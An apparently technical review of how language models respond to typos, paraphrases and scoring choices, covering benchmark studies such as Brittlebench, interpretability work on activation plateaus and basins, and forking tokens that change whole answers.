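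The largest drops came when models had to write code. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, word-level edits reduced Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the errors into their programs, producing invalid lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". HumanEval's prompts include the start of the function to be completed, so the edits damaged code as well as instructions. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how models handle a typo in an ordinary request. On school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%.

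A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but many of these changes were small. *Brittlebench* compares rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six models gives a correlation of 0.94. When the prompts included worked examples, most edits left the average correlation between 0.90 and 0.97, or about one such swap. In prompts without worked examples, the quotation-mark and line-break edits lowered it to 0.67 and 0.63, a substantial reordering.

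### Hard questions and sensitive questions

An accuracy of 50% can mean two very different things. One model may answer half of the questions correctly however they are worded and always miss the other half. Another may answer every question correctly in half of its wordings. *Brittlebench* tells these cases apart by splitting the variance of the results. It records a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one, and then uses the identity

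total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question

The first term on the right measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much correctness changes between wordings of the same question. If a model answers a question correctly in a share p of its wordings, the variance within that question is p × (1 − p). Both models in the example have a total variance of 0.25. All of the first model's variance comes from difficulty, because p is always 0 or 1, while all of the second model's comes from the wording, because p is 0.5 for every question.

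The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. It was around half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Differences between wordings accounted for more of the total than difficulty did on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The reverse was true on the other four benchmarks.

These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because each model answered each version of a question only once. A model's answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt, so the full split has three parts:

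total variance = difficulty + wording + chance variation between runs

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, however it is worded. If each wording is run once, the scores for each question are a random mix of ones and zeros, with a variance of about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two-part split counts nearly all of this variance as an effect of wording, although none of it is. Running each wording several times would separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The split probably overstates the effect of wording only slightly for Claude, which ran at temperature zero (greedy decoding), though rounding differences between runs can still change an answer.

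The score also depends on the edits, since harsher ones raise it for any model. It misses some changes in a model's answers too, because switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect correctness.

### When the scoring method causes the variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format. They compared two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without using a written reply. Sclar and colleagues obtained most of their results this way. In the alternative method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks whether the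 written reply means the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with only 0.5 points with the judge. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but that range is probably a misprint, because 12 values that span 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.

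Rankings also became more stable, though not on every benchmark. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. Scoring by rule can work well with good rules. On mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

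People checked a sample of these results by marking the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and wrong under others. This share was 12% on SimpleQA (a test of short factual answers), 14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain these differences.

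Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge thus hardly changed, even though its answers switched between right and wrong on about one question in seven. Changing the template can correct one answer and make another wrong, and the two changes cancel out in the average. Hua and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion for benchmark averages but doesn't show that individual answers are stable, which matters to a user who asks a single question.

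### Replies that lose the requested format

Rewording a prompt can also change the form of the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, wrote 150 queries of four types, with five variants of each query, and gave them to five small models from 2025 at temperature zero. Some of the queries asked for a bare label or a single letter, but the models often answered variants of these in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word, and about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. The type of task predicted this change of form better than the choice of model did.

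A program that looks for an exact label marks all such conversational replies wrong, including those that give the right answer in other words. Extracting the label from a longer sentence wouldn't fix this, because most of the replies didn't contain it. But when software passes a model's output to another program, losing the format is a failure even if a human reader would accept the answer. Whether the model is to blame depends on how the prompt was reworded, because a conversational reply is reasonable if the new wording weakens the request for a bare label.

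### The wording of the answer options

Scoring by probability makes a model sensitive to the wording of the answer options, which most tests of prompt sensitivity leave unchanged. The method computes log P(answer | question), the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each option's exact wording, and picks the option with the highest value. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about ecological relationships on which a small model gave the wrong option, "mutualism", a score of −3.6 and the correct one, "parasite-host", −4.2. Rewording the correct option as "parasitism" raised its score to −0.5, making it about 40 times as probable, and the model got the question right.

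To rule out differences in knowledge, they trained two English models with 1 billion parameters on the same documents. One was trained on the original text, and the other on a version machine-translated into Spanish and back. Under standard scoring, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

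Their remedy, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases to every option and gives the option the score of its most probable version:

score of option i = highest log P(version of option i | question)

Applying the paraphrases to all answer options reduced the gap between the two models on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the second model moved ahead by 1.3 points. Including all options is essential. When Janeiro and colleagues used the most favorable wording for only the correct option, the original English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points, and it fell by about 12 when they did so for only the wrong options. Wording alone could therefore move the result by about 20 points.

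Scoring each answer by its most probable paraphrase doesn't always give a more accurate measure of a model's knowledge. On one question, a model correctly scored "They slow down" above "They speed up". With the most probable paraphrases, "Their speed decreases" scored −8.2 and "Their speed increases" scored −8.1, so the model got the question wrong. The original wording may have hidden a gap in its knowledge. ParaEval tests whether a model can show knowledge of a fact in at least one wording, rather than whether it gives the same answer in every wording.

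ParaEval removed only 14% to 32% of the gap between English and Spanish scores for open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The developers of those models didn't train them on matched texts, so much of the remaining gap could reflect real differences in ability.

### How far the results agree

*Brittlebench* asked its models to write out a letter, so the wording of the answer options can't have distorted its results in the way that Janeiro and colleagues describe. But its program counts a reply without a readable tag as wrong, and this seems to have happened often in some tests. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing at random would give about 20% or more on these benchmarks, so much of the drop must come from missing or unreadable answers.

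Claude's results point the same way. Typos, deleted words and runs of spaces lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points in the main experiment. The drop was 2.8 points in a separate analysis of the same three edits that left out every question for which the program couldn't find an answer. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second appears to pool questions across benchmarks while the first gives each benchmark equal weight. Unreadable answers probably still explain part of the difference.

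The kind of edit explains more of the disagreement. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question but never misspelled the question. The closest equivalent in *Brittlebench* is its paraphrases. When the prompt contained no worked examples, only GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points to them. With worked examples, Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.3 points and Qwen3 8B lost 3.2, while the other open-weight models lost at most 1.6. Both studies find that fluent rewording usually changes average accuracy only slightly. The large losses come from heavy typos and odd characters, which Hua and colleagues didn't test.

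The standard deviation of 0.5 points describes an average over a whole benchmark, whereas the brittleness score of one half describes changes on individual questions. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and half of that is 0.08. The model would reach this figure if it answered 32% of the questions correctly in exactly half of their wordings and its results on the others never changed. That is roughly in line with the 27% of questions on which Hua and colleagues found at least one change, although their edits were milder.

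Together, the studies suggest that fluent paraphrases usually have little effect on a model's average score but change a noticeable share of its individual answers. They also suggest that heavy typos lower accuracy even in strong models. The clearest exception to the small effect on average scores is GPT-5, which lost about 5 points under paraphrase. Rescoring its replies with a judge would show whether it gave wrong answers or gave right ones in an unexpected format.

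### Reasoning and newer models

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced the harm from word-level edits in *Brittlebench*. In the analysis that left out unreadable answers, it raised accuracy on unedited questions from 92.0% to 93.0%. The loss from the edits fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, and better-rated reasoning more often led to a correct answer. The link between ratings and correct answers is weak evidence, because GPT-5 had the correct answer when it rated the reasoning.

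Other tests suggested that reasoning could make typos more harmful. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with typos at a rate of 10%. In standard mode, wrong keystrokes cut accuracy from 95% to 79% on questions about everyday physics, but only from 97% to 93% on school mathematics. Swapped letters did more damage in mathematics than wrong keys did, cutting accuracy to 82%. With reasoning switched on, wrong keys lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest loss for any commercial model in the comparison. The test used 100 questions per task, so a score of 79% has a margin of error of about 8 points. This sample is large enough to show that typos reduce accuracy, but too small to establish that reasoning increases the loss.

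The effect of reasoning also differs between models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that watch a robot attempt a task and score how well it followed an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to rewording, but it made the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen3 model more sensitive. Within a family, larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones.

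Individual answers still change even when reasoning keeps average accuracy steady. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for Qwen3 models with thinking on. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only fell from 72.9% to 72.3%, but 8% of its answers didn't match the original ones, and the mismatch was 9.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The mismatch was about 20% on SimpleQA, where both models answered very few questions correctly, so models seem to be least consistent where they are mostly guessing.

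*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability on questions of judgment. It asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as sudden rain falling on a dog and a watercolor painting. Two judges had to approve each paraphrase, and each model answered every version four times at its lowest thinking setting. Across 262 pairs of prompts, the paraphrases caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. As with accuracy, the overall rate can stay stable while answers to individual prompts change.

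Few results are available for the models of late 2026. The newest model named in these tests of typos and rewording is GPT-5.4, so the tests don't show how much its successors have improved.

### Edits that should change the answer

All the edits in *Brittlebench* preserve the correct answer, so a model that ignored much of a question's detail could still look robust. Ismailov and Asanova test for this failure in a coding experiment. When they swapped key words such as "max" and "min", 54% of programs departed from the old solution if the function kept its descriptive name, and 66% did if it had a neutral name.

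The 54% figure covers prompts with one to ten successive swaps. The share of programs that still passed the original tests fell as the swaps accumulated, to below 30% for most models after ten, so models overlooked a single changed word more often than the overall figure suggests. Ordinary coding errors inflate the figure, but models may also have been penalized for correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words and nobody wrote new tests for the altered problems, so the old solution may still have been correct in some cases.

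Technical jargon had even less effect than swapped key words. Ismailov and Asanova replaced one ordinary word at a time with an obscure term, and 56% of programs still passed the original tests when the function kept its name. In one problem, which asks for the number of segments in a string, they changed "characters" first to "scalars", then to "glyphs" and eventually to "phonemes" and "morphemes". All six models still split the string at its spaces. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a request to count sequences of "non-space morphemes" makes little sense and the original task is a sensible guess at what the user wants. Swapping "max" for "min" is a better test of whether a model follows the text, because the changed request is much less ambiguous.

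Reasoning models did no better than standard models. Ismailov and Asanova tested them only on problems with neutral function names, where the reasoning models kept the old solution slightly more often. The difference was 1.6 points for swapped key words, which is within the range of chance, and 4 points for jargon. More than half of their written explanations that clearly differed from the original came with a program that still passed the original tests, so a model's description of a new task is poor evidence that its code solves that task.

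## Flat regions and steep boundaries inside the network

An edit to the prompt immediately changes the network's activations, but it changes the answer only if the later layers carry the difference through to the output. To study this, researchers replace the residual stream's vector at one position with a slightly different vector and run the remaining layers. Because vectors can change gradually, these experiments also show what happens between two prompts.

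### Moving from one activation to another

The basic experiment comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. It has four steps:

1. Run prompts A and B, and save each one's vector at the last position after the first layer. Call these vectors a and b.
2. Run prompt A again, but replace a with a + α(b − a). Repeat this for 50 values of α between 0 and 1.
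3. Each time, measure how far the last position's vector after the final layer has moved from where prompt A normally puts it.
4. Divide these distances by the distance at α = 1, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1.

If the output changed in proportion to the input, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. Qwen2 0.5B continues "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet", but continues the same text ending in "in" instead of "very" with "a". The curve for this pair of prompts was flat at first, jumped partway along and then flattened again. The gap between the logits of "quiet" and "a" changed similarly, so the jump affects the prediction as well as the internal vectors. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight.

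Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts, or activation plateaus, stable regions. They infer from the straight curves that similar prompts lie in the same region. That inference is uncertain because the curves are divided by the final distance, so a straight curve could describe a small total change or a large one.

Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. Larger models had sharper jumps in both the OLMo family (1 and 7 billion parameters) and the Qwen2 family (0.5 to 7 billion). In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, and they became sharper during training. To see where the sharpness came from, the researchers mapped a plane through three points in activation space and colored each point on it by how closely its output resembled the outputs from those three. Before training, the colors blended smoothly.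 During training, solid patches formed and the borders between them narrowed. Some maps suggested that existing patches had split.

The response also depends on how many layers follow the change. When the swap was made after the seventh layer of Qwen2 1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. This suggests that many layers each contribute a little to the effect.

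The regions are also much larger than the polytopes in an older description of neural networks. A polytope is a region of input space in which every unit stays on the same side of zero. Janiak and colleagues counted sign changes among the 4,864 gating units in the last layer of Qwen2 0.5B. Hundreds or thousands of units typically changed sign between two prompts, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary between regions. Most polytope boundaries therefore have little effect on the output.

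### Meaning or last token?

In Janiak and colleagues' larger sample, pairs of prompts whose curves never had a slope above 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs whose slope rose above 10 ended in different tokens. One pair with a nearly straight curve was "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except the last word. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token's embedding. The experiment therefore shows that the network separates different final tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the regions follow differences in meaning, as Janiak and colleagues conclude.

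No text produces the vectors between a and b, so replacing the last token jumps straight from one to the other, across any boundary between them. Changing an earlier token affects the last position only through attention, so the vector there can move little enough to stay within a plateau.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved the activation of each of 1,000 ten-token prompts toward that of another prompt in GPT-2 small, in steps of 0.5. The two activations were about 40 apart on average, and a typical activation had a length of 56. The output changed fastest after about 41 steps, or a distance of 21, which is roughly halfway. A full swap between two prompts therefore usually goes well past the steepest point.

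When they moved instead toward random points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the steepest change came later, at a distance of about 26. Giglemiani and colleagues also started from random points and found less pronounced plateaus around them than around real activations. So a plateau depends on more than the region of space that activations occupy.

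They then built more realistic synthetic activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active components, each with its own direction. Combining components at random, even with realistic frequencies and strengths, produced the activations with the steepest surroundings. Matching the angles between components made the surroundings flatter, but real activations still had the flattest plateaus.

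Comparisons between directions depend heavily on the baseline. Earlier work found that the errors of sparse autoencoders affected GPT-2's output far more than random changes of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) report in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this effect no longer looked abnormally large when they used a more realistic baseline.

### Directions that the network responds to

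*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the most careful test of directions so far. It starts from superposition, the theory that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, that the model represents as a direction. With more features than dimensions, these directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. A network that computes with features stored this way would have to suppress this interference while still responding to real features. The paper calls this feature-specific error correction.

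They changed activations by rotating them, which keeps their length constant and so separates the effect of direction from that of size. To rotate an activation a by an angle α toward a direction d, they computed

new activation = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × |a| × d

where d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. They rotated the last position's vector at layer 2 and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the largest response that both directions could reach. It therefore marks a point well up the slope, not the edge of the flat part.

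A single threshold for all directions didn't work. The most responsive direction changed next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive one. A model can therefore be nearly flat along one direction and steep along another at the same activation.

The main test compares pure directions with mixtures of two. For pure directions, they mostly used contrastive directions, each of which is the average difference between the activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances at which each direction alone breaks the plateau, and let x and y be the distances moved along each when a mixture breaks it. They fitted the exponent p in

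(x / r₁)ᵖ + (y / r₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, this is the equation of an ellipse, and an equal mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same relative distance as either direction alone. With a larger p, the curve bulges outward toward a rectangle, and a mixture has to go further than a single direction. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, an equal mixture has to go 5% further when p = 2.3, 12% when p = 3, and at most 41% however large p is.

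For Gemma 2 9B, they found:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO (found by searching for large effects) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

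The differences between random pairs are the most informative control because, like contrastive directions, they come from real activations, but they don't correspond to any concept. Their exponent p stayed close to 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. Contrastive directions also had an average p above 2 in five other models and under every change of layer, threshold and distance measure that they tried. The plateaus in Gemma 2 9B are notable because Janiak and colleagues, who had found stable regions in several model families, named Gemma as an exception.

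When the exponent p is 2, the response depends on a sum of squares, which has at most d independent axes in d dimensions. Such a response can't favor more than d directions over all others, but superposition would require it to. This limit doesn't apply when p is above 2.

The measured effect is small, since an exponent of 2.3 corresponds to a difference of about 5%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew exactly, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features. Imperfect directions could therefore explain the low value. But that network's design makes it remove noise, so the result doesn't show that language models do the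 same.

Plateaus could also reflect a general robustness learned in training, or a tendency of later layers to move unusual activations back toward the surface on which normal ones lie. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. The results are good evidence that the network treats some meaningful directions differently from their mixtures, but weaker evidence for the mechanism the theory proposes.

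### Barriers between natural activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied circles of activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each circle is centered at the origin and passes through a real activation, so every point on it has the same length as that activation. They ran each circle through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle increased. The faster the output moves, the farther apart neighboring points are after passing through the layers.

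When a circle passed through the activations of two randomly chosen tokens, the speed was low around each activation and high in between. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed areas basins and the peak between them a velocity barrier. They repeated the test with Gaussian activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones, and with shuffled activations that took each coordinate from a different real activation. Both kinds also lay in basins, but two synthetic activations generally shared a single basin with no barrier between them.

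To measure the difference, they scored each pair by the height of its barrier, or zero if the pair shared a basin. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen natural pair scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Comparison with natural pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian activations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
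| Shuffled activations | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The barriers became visible only over several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. The speed profiles of single layers showed no significant difference between natural and synthetic activations. This fits the earlier finding that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow the change.

A second measure compares an activation's length before and after a block of layers. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. After passing through more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at nearly the same rate as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the network moving the synthetic activations toward regions that natural ones occupy. This evidence is indirect, because two vectors can grow at the same rate without being similar in other ways. Finlayson and colleagues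 also found separate basins for refusal and compliance, and for different languages, and used the language basins to adjust steering strength.

Their pairs came from random positions in random documents, so most involved unrelated tokens. Finlayson and colleagues expect the results to be more complicated for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. A small edit to the input usually produces such pairs at the positions after it.

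### Why paraphrases drift apart

Liu and Chu seem to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group equivalent prompts together. They found that the distance between the hidden states of paraphrases grew to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B, while the middle layers of ResNet, an image classifier, brought images of the same class closer together.

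The comparison with ResNet uses two different scales. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done the same for the language model, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Activations generally get longer as they pass through the layers, as Finlayson and colleagues observed, and this alone increases the distances. Two vectors 30° apart are about 0.5 apart at length 1 and about 52 apart at length 100. One would have to compare angles to find out whether paraphrases really separate.

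The prompts also differ in which token is likely to come next. Liu and Chu combined each question with 12 templates, some ending with "Answer:", some with the text of the last answer option, and some with an instruction to reply with a letter. After "Answer:" the next token should be a letter, but after the last option it could well be a line break. To predict the next token correctly, a model has to distinguish these prompts, even though they contain the same question.

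Their upper bound also leaves out the Taylor remainder, so it limits only the linear prediction, and the true change can exceed it. A valid bound would replace the gradient's length at one prompt's hidden state with the Lipschitz constant along the line between the two states. The two bounds differ most when the first state lies on a plateau and the second lies beyond a steep boundary. The gradient at the first state is then close to zero, so their formula predicts almost no change where a large one occurs.

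The rise of their bound from layer to layer doesn't explain sensitivity either. For any two prompts, the difference in the final log probability is the same whichever layer one uses to predict it. If the bound on that difference grows with depth, the bound is getting looser.

Liu and Chu also tested their explanation by replacing one prompt's hidden state with that of its paraphrase partway through the network. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed by 2.49 on average between two versions of a question, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. They conclude that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity. But copying the state removes every difference between the two vectors,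 including their direction, so the test can't single out distance as the cause. It does show that the replaced state carries much of the effect of the wording, and more of it in later layers.

### How damping and separation fit together

A network can damp small changes and still keep different prompts apart. Suppose that an activation is a single number, that real text produces only whole numbers, and that every layer replaces x with

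x − 0.1 × sin(2πx)

Each layer leaves whole numbers unchanged and moves every other number toward the nearest whole number, except for numbers exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

| Starting points | Distance at the start | After one layer | After five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layers almost erase a change from 0 to 0.1, but they push 0.4 and 0.6 apart because a boundary runs between them. The prompts at 0 and 1 remain distinct. Each layer's slope is modest, between about 0.4 and 1.6, but the effect builds up over five layers.

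This example also shows how Liu and Chu's upper bound, the gradient multiplied by the distance moved, fails. After five layers, the slope at 0 is about 0.007, so the bound for a move from 0 to 1 is also about 0.007. The output actually changes by 1, which is about 140 times the bound.

In a real network, whether the effect of an edit fades depends on the size and direction of the change it causes, and on how close the original activation is to a boundary. The experiments on plateaus mostly moved activations to points that no text produces, or between unrelated tokens. Liu and Chu compared real prompts, but many of those prompts differed in their last token. These results are compatible, but they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase with the same ending crosses a boundary.

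### How far the last vector can move

After the final layer, the model only has to multiply its last hidden state h by each token's output vector and apply softmax, which is simple enough to analyze directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use this to define the Token Constraint Bound, which they describe as the largest change in h that a prediction can withstand before it changes significantly:

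bound = ε / √(sum over all tokens of oᵢ² × |wᵢ − μ|²)

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its output vector, μ is the probability-weighted average of all output vectors, and ε is the amount by which the whole list of probabilities may change. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a small change in h, so a large bound means they respond only weakly.

The bound doesn't give the distance at which the most likely token changes. It relies on a linear approximation around h, and it limits the change in all the probabilities without checking which token comes first. Because the logits depend linearly on h, one can calculate the true distance exactly. For two tokens, it is the logit margin divided by the distance between their output vectors. The table compares the two for a vocabulary of two tokens whose output vectors are 1 apart, with ε = 1, the value that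 Liu and colleagues use:

| Probability of the top token | Token Constraint Bound | Distance at which the top token changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 71 | 4.6 |

In each case, the top token changes after h has moved much less than the bound. Changing ε scales every value in the middle column by the same factor, so no choice of ε makes the two columns agree. Liu and colleagues say they use the bound to compare prompts, and that its absolute value matters less.

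Even comparisons can mislead when the model is uncertain. If the probability is spread over many tokens, each oᵢ² is tiny, so the bound is large even though the top token barely leads. On 309 varied prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with how widely the probability was spread and −0.40 with the logit margin, so a higher bound tended to go with a smaller lead for the top token. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the correlation with the margin was 0.62, so the bound is a better guide to the top token's stability there.

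The bound can still show how context affects a prediction. When Liu and colleagues asked whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the model gave "No" a probability of 98%, and the bound was 4.5. They then added one worked example wrongly stating that 5.21 is greater than 5.8. The model switched to "Yes" with a probability of 85%, and the bound fell to 1.9.

An answer can be wrong even when the bound is high. The model correctly answered a school mathematics problem about how many branches a worker trimmed per tree, with a bound of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that he works seven days a week reduced accuracy to zero but raised the bound to 47. With a different instruction and no worked examples, the bound rose to about 49,000 and the answer was still wrong.

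## How one token or one rounding error changes a whole answer

Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for all later ones, so once two runs choose different tokens, their later predictions start from different inputs. The experiments on activation plateaus concern a single prediction, but a long answer requires thousands. Even if the network almost always damps a small disturbance, the disturbance can change the rest of the answer if it changes one token.

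Suppose a typo or a rounding error has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, given that all earlier tokens stayed the same. A 2,000-token answer then has a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, of staying identical, and about an 86% chance of diverging.

| Chance of a flip per token | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
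| 1% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance that a small change flips the model's choice of token varies greatly from token to token. For most tokens, the top choice's logit is well above the runner-up's, so flips happen mainly where the two nearly tie.

Answers with different wording can still reach the same result. Suppose a disturbance changes the wording of 86% of answers, the model has a 90% chance of solving any given problem, and after a divergence it continues as if making a fresh attempt. Two fresh attempts differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so the disturbance changes whether the answer is right in about 16% of all cases. If the model instead always solves the same nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth, correctness never changes, even though 86% of answers still diverge in wording.

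### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a way to find the tokens that decide an answer. They applied it to GPT-3.5 in three steps:

1. Generate one answer with greedy decoding.
2. At every position, try each likely token (up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%) and sample 30 continuations from it.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from every continuation, and compare the answers that follow different tokens.

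A token is a forking token if replacing it with another likely token changes the outcome of the rest of the text. Searching for these tokens uses about a million tokens per answer, so Bigelow and colleagues tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

In one case, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth as a step toward the final answer. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of a false statement about the actress Mia Sara. Almost all continuations from that point ended with Mia Sara. Other tokens that changed the answer looked trivial. In a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 21, an opening parenthesis after the words "weekly consumption" made $3,528 the most likely answer, while the word "by" made it $504.

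A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a task of joining the last letters of four names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on school mathematics and none on a simple task about coin flips. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that an answer avoids every token that would shift the outcome sharply, which means by about 42 percentage points for a question with two possible answers. The average chance was only 13% to 33%, depending on the task, and 20% even for coin flips.

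These survival figures are less reliable than the individual examples. The formula in the paper subtracts the product of the risks at all positions from 1, which would give a survival chance near 1 for a long answer. The reported values fall along the answer, so they probably come from the standard formula, which multiplies the chances of surviving each position. A more serious problem is that the method samples continuations according to their probability and then weights each by its probability again. One likely continuation can then outweigh the other 29, which can make two sets of outcomes look very different by chance.

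Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, found similar forks in chess analysis by two open models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. In one example, the greedy answer began "Let's analyze the position step by step" and recommended advancing a pawn to b5. Modenbach then kept the same prompt but replaced "position" in the answer with the second most likely token, "step". The new answer continued with the same words as the first for a while, then diverged and recommended moving a knight to c5.

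In both versions, the model had lost track of the board. It omitted White's queen and listed a knight on a square that the knight had already left. Several moves may therefore have been about equally likely, so an incidental word could decide between them. Modenbach collected 4,000 such forks by trying every swap of the top two tokens and keeping those that changed the recommended move, so the collection doesn't show how common forks are. The swaps typically changed a chess engine's evaluation by about 0.9 pawns.

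### Cliff tokens in mathematics

A fork can lead to a better answer or a worse one. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens that make a correct answer much less likely. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems. At each position in a model's solution, they sampled 64 continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. A token is a cliff if the share of correct continuations falls by more than

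0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the difference

when the model adds that token. In one solution, Llama 3.1 8B had to factorize 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged. Most continuations from that point led to wrong answers, and the solution itself ended with 22 instead of 25.

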